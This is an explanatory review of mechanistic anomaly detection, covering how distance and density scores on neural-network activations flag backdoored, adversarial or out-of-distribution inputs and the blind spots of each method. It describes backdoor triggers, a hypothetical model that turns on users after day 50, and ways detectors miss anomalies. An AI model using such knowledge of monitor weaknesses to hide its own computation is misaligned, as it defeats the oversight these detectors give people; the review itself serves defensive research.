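# Detecting anomalous computation from the geometry of neural network activations

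## What counts as an anomalous computation, and where would it show?

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the problem of noticing when a neural network produces an output for an unusual internal reason, even if the output looks ordinary. One family of methods uses the geometry of the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers record where ordinary inputs land in the space of possible activations and flag new inputs that land elsewhere. Most of the tools come from the older fields of out-of-distribution detection, which aims to spot inputs unlike the training data, and backdoor detection, which aims to spot behaviour that an attacker has planted in a network.

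### Activations as points in a space

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a vector, which is a list of numbers, combines the numbers using weights learned in training, and passes on a new vector of numbers called activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the network as a learned algorithm that transforms its activations step by step into an output. The length of the vector at a given layer depends on the network. SwinV2-B, an image classifier that *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examines, reduces each picture to 1,024 numbers just before its final layer.

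Language models of the usual type, called transformers, split text into short pieces (tokens) and keep one running vector for each token. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Two kinds of component work on it: attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and small networks called MLPs, which process one token's vector at a time. The tutorial *The Residual Stream* breaks the work of every component into the same moves: read the current vector, compute something from it, add the result back. If h(n) is a token's vector after n layers, then

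h(n+1) = h(n) + what the attention heads add + what the MLP adds.

A transformer's components pass information to each other only through the residual stream. If an MLP in layer 5 uses the output of an attention head in layer 3, that information must pass through the stream, which makes the stream a natural place to look for signs of an unusual computation. The amount of data is manageable. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, *gears level mental models of transformer interpretability* treats the stream behind one prediction as a table of 12 layers by 768 numbers.

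At any one layer, each input is a point, and ten thousand inputs form a cloud. Distance and density mean the same in 1,024 dimensions as they do on a sheet of paper. A classifier tends to group pictures of the same class together, so its cloud breaks up into clusters. These are longer in some directions than in others because normal inputs vary much more in some respects than in others. Every layer has its own cloud, and an input can be in a dense part of one layer's cloud but at the edge of the next layer's.

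### Four targets

Papers in this area point similar detectors at different things, and it is easy to read success at one as success at another.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the data that defines normal. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a car shown to an animal classifier. In its formal definition, one probability distribution is OOD relative to another if nearly all of its probability lies in regions that hold almost none of the other's. This definition depends only on inputs and labels. Under the same convention, a blurred photograph of a dog is still in-distribution because "dog" is still the right answer, even though the blur may well change the network's activations.

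An adversarial example is an input that someone has tuned to make an unaltered network produce a particular output. A reader commenting on Erik Jenner's 2024 post *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* proposed using automated search to find a string of text that makes a language model answer "170" to any sum. The answer would then no longer depend on the sum, so the model's usual arithmetic would probably not be producing it. It is less clear whether adversarial images cause anomalous computation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) cites earlier work according to which such images exploit real regularities of the image classes that people had not known about. If so, the network may be using a cue that it also uses on ordinary photographs, and the unusual input would not involve an anomalous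 computation.

A backdoored input sets off behaviour that someone planted during training. In *BadNets* (2017), researchers trained a traffic-sign detector to read stop signs as speed-limit signs whenever a particular mark, the trigger, appeared on them. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign as the trigger, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The network was about as accurate as an unaltered one on signs without a trigger, so it would have passed ordinary testing. Unlike an adversarial attack, which changes only the input, this attack also changes the network.

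A mechanistic anomaly occurs when a network gives its output for a different internal reason than it does on inputs where people trust it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the example of a network that can label an image "airplane" because it has the features of an airplane or because it contains a checkerboard trigger. An input that triggers a backdoor therefore causes one kind of mechanistic anomaly, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) input may or may not cause one.

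Some evidence suggests that networks process these categories differently. Keenan and colleagues made many small changes to the weights of one backdoored image classifier and measured how the losses on different inputs varied together. When they plotted the correlations, backdoored, adversarial and OOD images formed separate groups, each apart from clean images. The experiment covered only one model, and two-dimensional plots of this kind can exaggerate the distance between groups.

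### The diamond in the vault

The idea of a mechanistic anomaly comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Paul Christiano wrote in 2022 for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. (ELK, short for eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of extracting what a model has learned about the world.) In its example, a diamond sits in a vault under several cameras, and a machine-learning model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to use those predictions to choose a plan that keeps the diamond safe. But the footage will show a diamond whether the diamond stays in place or a thief takes it and either tampers with the cameras or leaves a fake. A model that predicts footage well will predict a diamond in both cases, so its output can't distinguish them.

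Christiano's proposal starts from a set of cases where the diamond appeared on camera and really was there. The normal reason is whatever explains why the model keeps predicting a diamond in those cases. Perhaps the model represents a stable arrangement of atoms and works out the light that reflects from it. The test for a new case is whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction. Suppose a thief swaps in a fake between two frames of video. The image stays the same, but only because somebody built the fake to reflect light in the same way. The explanation fails because the arrangement of atoms in the vault was not stable. Christiano adds that if a thief somehow left the diamond on camera for the normal reason, it would be plausible to define that action as not stealing it.

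More generally, let f be some property of the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts a safe-looking diamond, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, we ask how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] can be explained by the reasons f varies across the trusted cases, and how much requires a reason that played no role in those cases.

A computation is anomalous when the model handles an input in an unusual way. An unusual input is not enough, because "a model might behave normally even on outliers", as ARC puts it. Mark Xu, who worked on the idea with Christiano, gave an example in a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. A network that has learned to add receives two numbers larger than any it has seen. If it adds them with the same algorithm as before, the computation is not anomalous.

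Whether a computation is anomalous then depends on what counts as a reason. Filan asked Xu about an AI that checks the date every day and behaves well until day 50, when it turns on its users. It runs the same check every day, so at one level of description day 50 involves no new mechanism. Xu answered that an honest explanation of the good behaviour has to include the fact that the check always came out the same way during training. On day 50 the check comes out differently, so the explanation no longer applies. This answer seems right, but it works only if the explanation is detailed enough to mention the check, and nobody has a rule for how much detail is enough.

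Jenner concedes that there is no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism and thinks that finding one may be the biggest part of the problem. In a personal overview of ARC's agenda, a researcher there writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that the work is mostly a low priority at ARC. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* takes up the further question of whether an efficient method could always tell two mechanisms apart. Experimenters work around the missing definition by planting a second mechanism themselves. Johnston and colleagues trained language models to answer correctly when a name like "Alice" appears in the prompt and to use a faulty rule of thumb when the name is like "Bob". When the faulty rule happens to give the correct answer, the output is the same under either name, although the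 model computes it differently.

### A partial explanation, without labels

Jenner describes mechanistic anomaly detection as similar to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what networks compute, except that no human has to understand the result. A simplified vault model shows why human understanding might not be necessary.

Suppose the model first works out which of three states the world is in: the diamond is safe, the diamond is gone and a screen in front of the camera shows a picture of it, or the diamond is gone and there is no screen. It then predicts the camera image from that state, and the first two states lead to the same image. An analyst studies the model only on plans that certainly involve no tampering, maps the parts of the network that matter on those inputs, and leaves the rest blank. The map is partial, but it is enough for every untampered case,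 where the value of each mapped part follows from the values of the parts that feed it.

Now suppose a thief puts up a screen. The mapped parts of the model represent the diamond as gone, which should lead the model to predict a picture of an empty vault, but it predicts a picture of a diamond. Something outside the mapped parts has affected the prediction. The analyst can flag the case without knowing what a screen is or that anyone has used one.

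That check did not use the meaning of any part. The same mismatch would appear if we erased the labels "diamond" and "image" and kept only the record of which parts feed which and how their values go together on trusted cases. To see this geometrically, suppose we reduce the model to two numbers. The first is 1 if the diamond is in the vault, and the second is 1 if the predicted image shows it. Trusted cases give (1, 1) or, after an open theft, (0, 0). The case with the screen gives (0, 1). Each value has appeared many times before, but the combination is new, and on a graph it lies well off the line that joins all the trusted points.

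A detector that measures distances within one layer is much cruder than the analyst's map, because it ignores which parts of the network feed into which. It can work only if the mismatch happens to make the whole vector look unusual.

### From mechanism to score

Geometric detection assumes that a different mechanism produces different activations, and that different activations produce a high anomaly score. Johnston and colleagues state this as the hypothesis that anomalous examples produce network behaviour that is a statistical outlier relative to normal behaviour. Keenan and colleagues identify the same assumption behind a wide range of detectors, and point out that an adversary can deliberately violate it.

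To detect a different mechanism, a detector needs it to change the activations by an amount that is large compared with the ordinary spread of the cloud, in a direction that the score takes into account. Some difference must exist, because a network is a fixed calculation. If two inputs gave exactly the same activations everywhere in one layer, and nothing bypassed that layer, everything after it would be identical too. But any two photographs of dogs also produce different activations, so a difference alone isn't enough. In *BadNets*, the traffic-sign networks had dedicated neurons in their last convolutional layer that encoded whether the trigger was present, but such a clean signal isn't guaranteed in general.

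In practice, people also reason backwards, from a high score to an unusual mechanism. That conclusion does not follow even if every unusual mechanism gives a high score, because other things may give one too. *TMT* (2026), which studies robots that act on camera images and spoken or written instructions, describes problems in both directions. A robot with a backdoor may go after the wrong object through a series of movements that each look plausible, while a legitimate but unfamiliar task can shift the data without any attack. Experiments therefore need to settle three separate questions: whether the mechanism changes the activations, whether a given score detects that change, and whether a high score indicates the mechanism.

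### Measuring a detector

Every detector here starts from a trusted set, a collection of inputs on which the network is assumed to work normally. Any mistake in that assumption carries over to the detector. The choice of trusted set also determines how hard the test is. Johnston and colleagues included only the easiest quarter of questions in theirs, with four of the Alice-like names, and tested on the hardest quarter, with names that were not in the trusted set. An earlier version of the task used only the names "Alice" and "Bob", so a detector could do well just by checking whether "Alice" was missing.

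From the trusted set the detector derives an anomaly score, a number for each input that rises as its activations depart from the trusted ones. The user picks a threshold and flags whatever scores above it. (Some papers reverse the sign, so that low means anomalous.)

An online detector scores each input as it arrives, using only the trusted set for comparison. An offline detector also uses the test inputs as a group. In the experiments in EleutherAI's *mad research update*, offline detectors had labels showing whether each input came from the trusted set or the test set, but not whether it was anomalous. Having the whole group can help a lot, since fifty test inputs clustered in the same unusual region are more suspicious than one. Johnston and colleagues compare the offline setting to gradually improving at catching a recurring fault, and the online setting to catching a dangerous fault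 the first time it occurs.

The most common measure of success is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counted as half. For example, if three normal inputs score 1.2, 2.0 and 3.5 and two anomalous inputs score 2.8 and 4.1, there are six pairs of one anomalous and one normal input. The anomalous input at 4.1 scores higher than all three normal inputs, and the one at 2.8 scores higher than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so raising 4.1 to 400 would not change it.

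AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a user has to pick one. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, describes performance at a single threshold, but researchers use the name for two different quantities. Zhang and colleagues treat anomalies as the positives, so the threshold catches 95% of anomalies and FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and Müller and Hein treat normal inputs as the positives. Their threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs, and FPR95 is the share of anomalies that the detector also accepts.

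FPR95 can differ greatly depending on whether the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs or to catch 95% of anomalies. For example, if a detector scores 90 of 100 anomalies above all 100 normal inputs and the other ten below them all, its AUROC is 0.9. A threshold that accepts 95 of the normal inputs also accepts the ten low-scoring anomalies, so FPR95 is 10%. A threshold that catches 95 of the anomalies has to be low enough to flag every normal input, so FPR95 is 100%. Papers do not always make clear which definition they use. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark, treats OOD samples as the positives but sets the threshold where 95% of the normal data is classified correctly. Taken literally, this would give every detector a false positive rate of 5%, so one of the two statements cannot describe the number it reports.

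Neither measure accounts for how rare anomalies are. Suppose one input in ten thousand is anomalous, and a detector catches 95% of anomalies while flagging 5% of normal inputs. In a million inputs, it will catch 95 of the 100 anomalies and raise about 50,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 530 is real.

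## How do distance and density scores turn activations into an alarm?

To build a geometric detector, developers choose a layer and a token position, run trusted inputs through the network, and save the activations at that point. They then fit a description of the cloud these activations form, which is the step where detectors differ most. They score each new input by how badly it fits that description, and combine the scores if they use several layers. Finally, they set a threshold using trusted inputs that weren't used for fitting.

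How early a detector can raise an alarm depends on which token it reads. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) fitted detectors to about 206,000 harmless examples and tested whether they flagged harmful text in six language models. These detectors read the residual stream at one middle-to-late layer, at the last token of the model's response, so they can raise an alarm only after the response is written. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) read the last token of the prompt instead, so their detector can stop a model before it writes anything. They use only 200 trusted examples and record what every layer adds to the residual stream.

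### Distance in units of normal spread

The simplest score is the straight-line distance from the mean of the trusted activations. But when those activations vary more in some directions than in others, the same distance can be ordinary in one direction and extreme in another.

Suppose a layer has two activations that are uncorrelated on trusted inputs, with mean 0 and standard deviations 3 and 0.5. The point (3, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean. The point (0, 1.5) is half as far from the mean, but three standard deviations away. If we divide each squared deviation by the variance in its direction, (3, 0) scores 3²/3² = 1 and (0, 1.5) scores 1.5²/0.5² = 9.

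Real activations are correlated, so we first have to rotate the axes. Let μ be the mean of the trusted activations and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how each pair of activations varies together. Its eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d are perpendicular directions along which the trusted data are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along vᵢ. If aᵢ = vᵢ · (z − μ) is how far a new point z deviates along vᵢ, the same division gives

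D²(z) = a₁²/λ₁ + a₂²/λ₂ + … + a_d²/λ_d = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, though many papers leave out the word "squared". Dividing each aᵢ by √λᵢ is called whitening, and D is ordinary distance after whitening.

The score suits trusted activations that form a single ellipsoidal cloud. If they follow a Gaussian distribution, the log of their density at z is a constant minus D²(z)/2, so ranking inputs by increasing distance is the same as ranking them by decreasing density. Scoring also takes little computation. If z has 4,096 entries, Σ⁻¹ has about 17 million, and scoring an input takes about that many multiplications, while an eight-billion-parameter model needs roughly eight billion to process one token.

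The vault example shows what the rotation adds. Suppose half the trusted cases are (1, 1) and half are (0, 0). Each number has mean 0.5 and variance 0.25, so without the rotation the case with the screen, (0, 1), scores 0.25/0.25 + 0.25/0.25 = 2, the same as every trusted case. With the rotation, one axis measures the difference between the two numbers. Trusted cases have no variance along that axis, so the detector catches the thief only because it divides any deviation there by zero, which gives an infinite score.

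### Fewer samples than dimensions

Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, which is often zero because n samples can vary in at most n − 1 directions. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) explains that the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse when n is much smaller than the number of dimensions. Llama-3-8B, one of the models that Min and colleagues tested, has 4,096 activations per layer, so with 200 examples the estimated variance is zero in at least 3,897 directions.

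An alternative is the "pseudoinverse", which ignores those directions and uses only the rest. But if the 200 trusted examples vary in all 199 directions available to them, each gets a squared distance of exactly 199, so the score no longer separates central examples from marginal ones.

The estimate is poor even before it breaks down completely. Ledoit and Wolf (2012) explain in *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices* that when there are many dimensions relative to samples, the largest estimated eigenvalues tend to be too large and the smallest too small. The score divides by these eigenvalues, so it gives the most weight to the directions whose variance the estimate understates. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) warns that low-variance directions can dominate the distance so much that a monitor will "alert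 everything".

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which moves every eigenvalue some fraction s of the way towards their average:

new λᵢ = (1 − s) λᵢ + s × (average eigenvalue).

In the two-variance example the average is 4.625. With s = 0.1 the variances become 8.56 and 0.69, and the two points score 1.05 and 3.27. With s = 0.5 the variances become 6.81 and 2.44, and the scores become 1.32 and 0.92, which reverses the order of the points. Too much shrinkage turns the Mahalanobis distance back into straight-line distance. Ledoit and Wolf's standard formula chooses s to minimise the expected error in the covariance matrix, but that value may not best separate anomalies from normal inputs. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026), a detector of industrial defects, uses a fixed s and describes an optional minimum for the eigenvalues.

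Another remedy is to project the activations onto the few directions in which trusted inputs vary most, and drop the others. *TrajGuard* (2026) does this with the hidden states of language models and then applies shrinkage as well. Projection hides any deviation in the dropped directions, and the evidence on how much that matters is mixed. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and tested it on photographs from CIFAR-10, which has other classes. The new images stood out in the 120 directions with the most variance and looked normal in the rest, so projection would have kept the signal. Min and colleagues report the opposite for backdoors and other attacks on language models, where the clearest signs were in directions that hardly vary on clean inputs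 and projection might well have lost them.

Min and colleagues avoid the problem by ignoring correlations within a layer. A full covariance matrix would have over eight million distinct entries, but they estimate only one mean and one variance for each activation, and 200 examples are enough for that. Because it ignores correlations, their method can't detect a mismatch like the one in the vault.

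### One centre or many

In a classifier, the mean of all the activations may lie in empty space between the class clusters. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore measure the distance to the nearest class mean:

score(z) = minimum over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the mean of class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes, estimated from each training example's deviation from its own class mean. The score suits clusters that are ellipsoids of the same size, shape and orientation.

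They justify this shape by arguing that if classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the probability of each class given the activations has exactly the form that a standard classifier's final layer computes. The converse doesn't hold, since many other distributions lead to the same final layer. They also found that assigning each image to the nearest class mean by this distance was about as accurate as the network's own classification. That is good evidence that the means are in the right places, but a detector depends on the edges of the clusters, where the fit can be bad. In the SwinV2-B classifier, Müller and Hein found many more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce and a different spread in each class. Rescaling every vector to length 1 reduced both problems.

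Ren and colleagues' relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀:

score(z) = minimum over c of [(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) − (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀)].

Up to constants, this compares how probable the activations are under the best-fitting class with how probable they are under the data as a whole. In directions where the classes don't differ, the two Gaussians are nearly the same, so their contributions cancel. Ren and colleagues simulated two classes in 1,024 dimensions. The anomalies differed from normal points only in the one dimension that separated the classes. The plain distance had an AUROC of 0.83, and the relative distance had an AUROC of 1.00.

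The same cancellation is a risk for mechanistic anomaly detection. If a backdoor pushes activations far along a direction unrelated to the classes, the relative score subtracts most of that deviation too. If the trusted set has no classes, the two terms are identical and the score is always zero. Johnston and colleagues tried a simplified relative distance on language models in preliminary experiments and dropped it because it did much worse than the plain distance.

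A Gaussian mixture model needs no class labels. It describes the cloud as a weighted sum of several Gaussians, p(z) = w₁p₁(z) + … + w_m p_m(z), and fitting it estimates the weights, means and covariances from the data. The score is −log p(z). Each component can have its own shape, but needs enough samples to estimate that shape. On the five larger models that Chen and colleagues tested, a mixture had an average AUROC of 0.903, against 0.893 for a single Gaussian.

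### Distance to neighbours

Neighbour methods keep the trusted activations themselves and fit no shape at all. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every vector to length 1 and use the distance to the k-th nearest trusted vector:

score(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

The detector used k = 50 for a network trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. With k = 1, a single anomaly included in the trusted set by mistake would be enough to make similar anomalies look normal.

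The cloud can now have any shape, and there is no covariance matrix to invert. But all directions count equally, so in the two-variance example a deviation of 1.5 in the narrow direction counts as smaller than one of 3 in the wide direction. The amount of computation also grows with the trusted set. Comparing one new vector with 206,000 stored vectors of 4,096 numbers each takes about 840 million multiplications, fifty times as many as the Mahalanobis distance. Approximate search is much faster, and Sun and colleagues cite millisecond searches through billions of images.

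A single threshold on neighbour distance also works badly when some clusters are tighter than others. Suppose trusted points are about 0.1 apart in one cluster and about 1 apart in another. A new point 0.5 from the tight cluster is suspicious, yet it has closer neighbours than any normal point in the loose cluster. The local outlier factor, a method from 2000, compares each point's density with that of its neighbours. It first defines the reach from a point p to a neighbour o as the distance between them or o's own k-th neighbour distance, whichever is larger. The local density of p is 1 divided by its average reach to its k nearest neighbours, and

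LOF(p) = average local density of p's neighbours ÷ local density of p.

The new point near the tight cluster has a local density of about 1/0.5 = 2, while its neighbours have about 1/0.1 = 10, so it scores about 10/2 = 5. Normal points in either cluster score about 1. The method works for clusters of different density, as long as density is roughly even within each neighbourhood. It needs the same neighbour search as the k-th neighbour distance, plus a stored density for every trusted point.

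### Reconstruction error and normalising flows

An autoencoder is a network with two parts. An encoder E compresses the activations into fewer numbers, and a decoder D tries to restore them. After training on trusted activations only, the score is what the network fails to restore:

score(z) = ‖z − D(E(z))‖².

This method assumes that normal activations lie near a lower-dimensional surface, possibly curved, and that the autoencoder can reproduce only points near it. Training the autoencoder takes most of the compute, and scoring takes one pass through it.

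In the simplest case, E and D are linear, and the best surface is the flat one along the directions of greatest variance. The error is then the squared deviation in all the other directions, which projection drops. If we keep only the wide direction of the two-variance example, (0, 1.5) has an error of 2.25 and (3, 0) an error of 0. But (300, 0) also has an error of 0, although it is a hundred standard deviations from the mean. Reconstruction error measures how far a point is from the surface but not where on the surface it lands, so it makes sense to pair it with a distance or density score.

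A normalising flow gives a density without a fixed shape. It is a network T that transforms activations reversibly into a simple distribution q, such as a standard Gaussian. The density follows from

log p(z) = log q(T(z)) + log |det J(z)|,

where J(z) is the matrix of T's derivatives and the second term corrects for how much T stretches or compresses space around z. In principle a flow can fit almost any cloud, although a continuous reversible map can't turn one connected blob into fully separate clusters, so some density is left between them. It needs a lot of training data and a network built so that the determinant is easy to compute.

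In the experiments here, that flexibility has helped little. Ren and colleagues fitted flows to each class of CIFAR-100 and got an AUROC of 0.761 at recognising CIFAR-10 images as foreign, compared with 0.749 for Gaussians. When they also subtracted a background model, the flows did worse than the Gaussians (0.783 against 0.810). Johnston and colleagues used a flow to transform the activations of their modified Llama models. The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.737 after the transformation and 0.741 without it, while the flow's own density had only 0.581. That last figure is hard to compare with the others because they had trained the flow on the original Llama model, so its density measures how unusual an activation is for that model and doesn't depend on the trusted set.

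### Sparse features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) expands the activations z into a much longer list of features, nearly all zero for any one input. The features are f = ReLU(W z + b), where W and b are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A second linear map turns f back into an approximation ẑ of the activations. Training minimises ‖z − ẑ‖² plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the features, which keeps most of them at zero. Some of the SAEs that Chen and colleagues used turn 4,096 activations into 16,384 features, of which about 100 are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept.

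Any of the scores above can use f in place of z, but sparsity also makes a simpler one possible. Johnston and colleagues count new features:

score(x) = number of features active on x that were never active on any trusted input.

This count requires no assumption about distances or shapes, but the trusted set must be large enough to activate every feature that normal inputs use. A feature active on one normal input in a thousand has an 82% chance of never appearing among 200 trusted examples, in which case it will count as anomalous whenever it does appear. The count also does not detect new combinations of familiar features. Training the SAE may take a long time, but scoring an input then requires only one multiplication by W and a lookup.

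Chen and colleagues instead score inputs only on the features that are active most often, ignoring rare and unseen ones. They group the trusted feature vectors into clusters and add up the absolute differences between a new input and the nearest cluster centre on those common features. The average AUROC on the five larger models was 0.904, about the same as the Gaussian mixture on raw activations. Dropping the rarer features made almost no difference on the three models with eight billion parameters, but it raised the AUROC from 0.781 to 0.900 on GPT-oss-20B and from 0.766 to 0.856 on Gemma-4-26B.

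The choice of score may not matter much. Johnston and colleagues compared detectors across datasets and layers, and found that the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the new-feature count. They conclude that detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions. The correlations support a slightly weaker conclusion, that the detectors succeed and fail on the same tasks, because two detectors with the same AUROC can still flag different inputs.

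### Low density and atypicality

A density score ranks the densest point as the most normal, but in high dimensions normal inputs may never land there.

For whitened Gaussian activations in 1,024 dimensions, D² is a sum of 1,024 squares that each average 1, so it averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45. Nearly every normal point therefore has a distance D between 30 and 34 from the mean. The density is highest at the mean, but there is almost no space near it, because halving the radius of a ball in 1,024 dimensions divides its volume by 2¹⁰²⁴. An input that landed exactly on the mean would get the lowest possible anomaly score, even though normal inputs almost never land near it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) suggests that this is why models that estimate the density of images sometimes give images from other datasets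 a higher density than their own training data.

A typicality test flags inputs whose log density is far from its normal average in either direction. For a Gaussian in d dimensions the score is

|log p(z) − average log p| = ½ |D²(z) − d|,

so points can be too close to the mean as well as too far away. Something similar happens in practice. Müller and Hein found that plain black or single-colour images, which produce unusually short activation vectors, often escape the Mahalanobis distance.

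The test still reduces each input to one number, so a point 32 standard deviations out in one direction and exactly average in the other 1,023 has D² = 1,024 and passes. The typical region is also hard to define for distributions more complex than a Gaussian. One workaround is to transform the data with a flow and check the distance from the centre there, but *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) cautions that this may require a far more accurate model than generating realistic samples does. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) combines a typicality score with reconstruction error.

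### Combining layers and setting the threshold

Scores from different layers are on different scales, so a plain sum would mostly reflect the layer with the largest scores. Lee and colleagues instead weight each layer's score, using logistic regression to learn the weights. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against photographs of house numbers, using all layers raised the AUROC from 0.939 to 0.984. However, logistic regression needs examples of both normal and anomalous inputs, and examples of a mechanism that is still unknown aren't available. Lee and colleagues report that their settings can also be tuned with training data alone.

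Min and colleagues need only trusted data. They standardise each layer's score by subtracting its trusted average and dividing by its standard deviation. This gives one score per layer, for a total of 28 to 48 depending on the model. They then compute a Mahalanobis distance on these scores, with shrinkage. The distance can raise an alarm when several layers are each slightly unusual, or when layers agree less than they normally do. It squares deviations, so unusually low layer scores also raise it, and it can catch inputs that are too close to the mean. The calculation slowed the models by less than 0.1%.

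The threshold is the score that a chosen share of trusted inputs exceeds. These inputs have to be separate from the ones used for fitting, because the fitted inputs pull the mean and covariance towards themselves and so score too low. Min and colleagues had only 200 examples, too few to set some aside, so they left out each example in turn, refitted the covariance that combines the layers, and scored the example they had left out. They set the threshold at the 90th percentile of those scores.

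That should have produced false alarms on 10% of clean inputs. In the backdoor experiments, the average was between 12.5% and 15.7%, depending on the model. Min and colleagues attribute this to random variation in a sample of only 200 examples, which is about two percentage points either way. But random variation should sometimes give rates below 10%, and all four averages were higher. Part of the cause may be that, as they describe the procedure, the means and variances within each layer were still computed from all 200 examples, including the one being scored.

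A stricter threshold needs more data. With 200 examples, the two or three highest scores determine the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. A stricter threshold also catches fewer anomalies, and even a detector with a high AUROC can miss many of them. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3-8B, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.913 but caught only 41% of the harmful text at a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless text.

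## What has out-of-distribution detection taught about when distances work?

Most of the evidence on distance scores comes from image classifiers. In a typical experiment, researchers take a network trained on ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes), fit a detector to its activations just before the final layer, and check whether the detector flags images from other sources. Detecting images from an unfamiliar source doesn't necessarily mean a detector will also catch unusual mechanisms. But these experiments cover dozens of networks, enough to show how normal activations must be distributed for a distance to work.

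### Vectors of different lengths

Müller and Hein tested the Mahalanobis distance on 44 ImageNet models against five sets of foreign images: NINCO (objects not in ImageNet's categories, checked to remove images that do contain them), SSB-Hard (categories close to ImageNet's), iNaturalist (plants), OpenImages-O (general photographs) and Textures (surface patterns). Averaged over the five sets, FPR95 (here the share of foreign images the detector accepts) ranged from 19.7% for the best model to 95.5% for the worst.

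More accurate classifiers did not reliably make better detectors. SwinV2-B labels 87.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 84.5% for an older vision transformer. But on NINCO, the detector accepted 58.2% of foreign images with SwinV2-B and 31.3% with the older model.

Müller and Hein trace much of this to the length of the activation vectors. If the activations of a class followed a Gaussian distribution, their squared length would be a sum of about a thousand terms whose random highs and lows mostly cancel. It would stay close to

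‖μ‖² + λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d,

the squared length of the class mean plus the total variance. In SwinV2-B the lengths varied far more than that, both within classes and between them.

Differences in vector length between classes matter because the detector uses one covariance matrix for all classes. Suppose the vectors of class A are three times as long as those of class B and also spread three times as widely, so along some direction the standard deviations are 3 and 1. The shared variance is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. A normal member of class A that lies 6 from the class mean (two standard deviations) scores 36/5 = 7.2. An anomaly that lies 4 from the mean of class B (four standard deviations) scores 16/5 = 3.2, so the detector ranks the normal input as more suspicious. If we first divide class A's vectors by three, both classes have a standard deviation of 1, and the scores become 4 for the normal input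 and 16 for the anomaly.

In SwinV2-B, short vectors got low anomaly scores whether or not the image was foreign, and many foreign images had short vectors. The detector caught more foreign images when Müller and Hein lengthened the images' vectors and fewer when they shortened them.

The proposed remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every vector by its own length before fitting the means and the covariance. This lowered the average FPR95 over the 44 models from 42.5% to 34.9%. On NINCO, the average FPR95 fell by 10.9 percentage points, and SwinV2-B's fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. On a SwinV2 model, rescaling also reduced the number of failed tests with simple synthetic images from 10 of 17 to none.

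Three models did not improve with rescaling. Two were vision transformers from a training recipe that already produced vectors of nearly constant length, and their FPR95 rose by about three points. That supports the explanation, since rescaling helped the models whose vector lengths varied too much. The third was a ResNet-50, for which the explanation is less clear.

Rescaling also discards each vector's length. If a hidden mechanism made a vector much longer without changing its direction, Mahalanobis++ could not detect it. The image experiments can't show how often that happens, because they contain no hidden mechanisms.

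### Which directions carry the signal

The Mahalanobis distance adds up a contribution from each direction of the cloud, so researchers can check which directions separate normal from foreign images. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, did this for several families of vision transformers, with ImageNet as the normal data and the same five foreign sets. With aᵢ the deviation along direction i and λᵢ its variance, they define the separation as

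Sᵢ = (average aᵢ² on foreign images − average aᵢ² on normal images) / λᵢ.

They also recomputed FPR95 using only the K directions with the most variance, and then only the K directions with the least.

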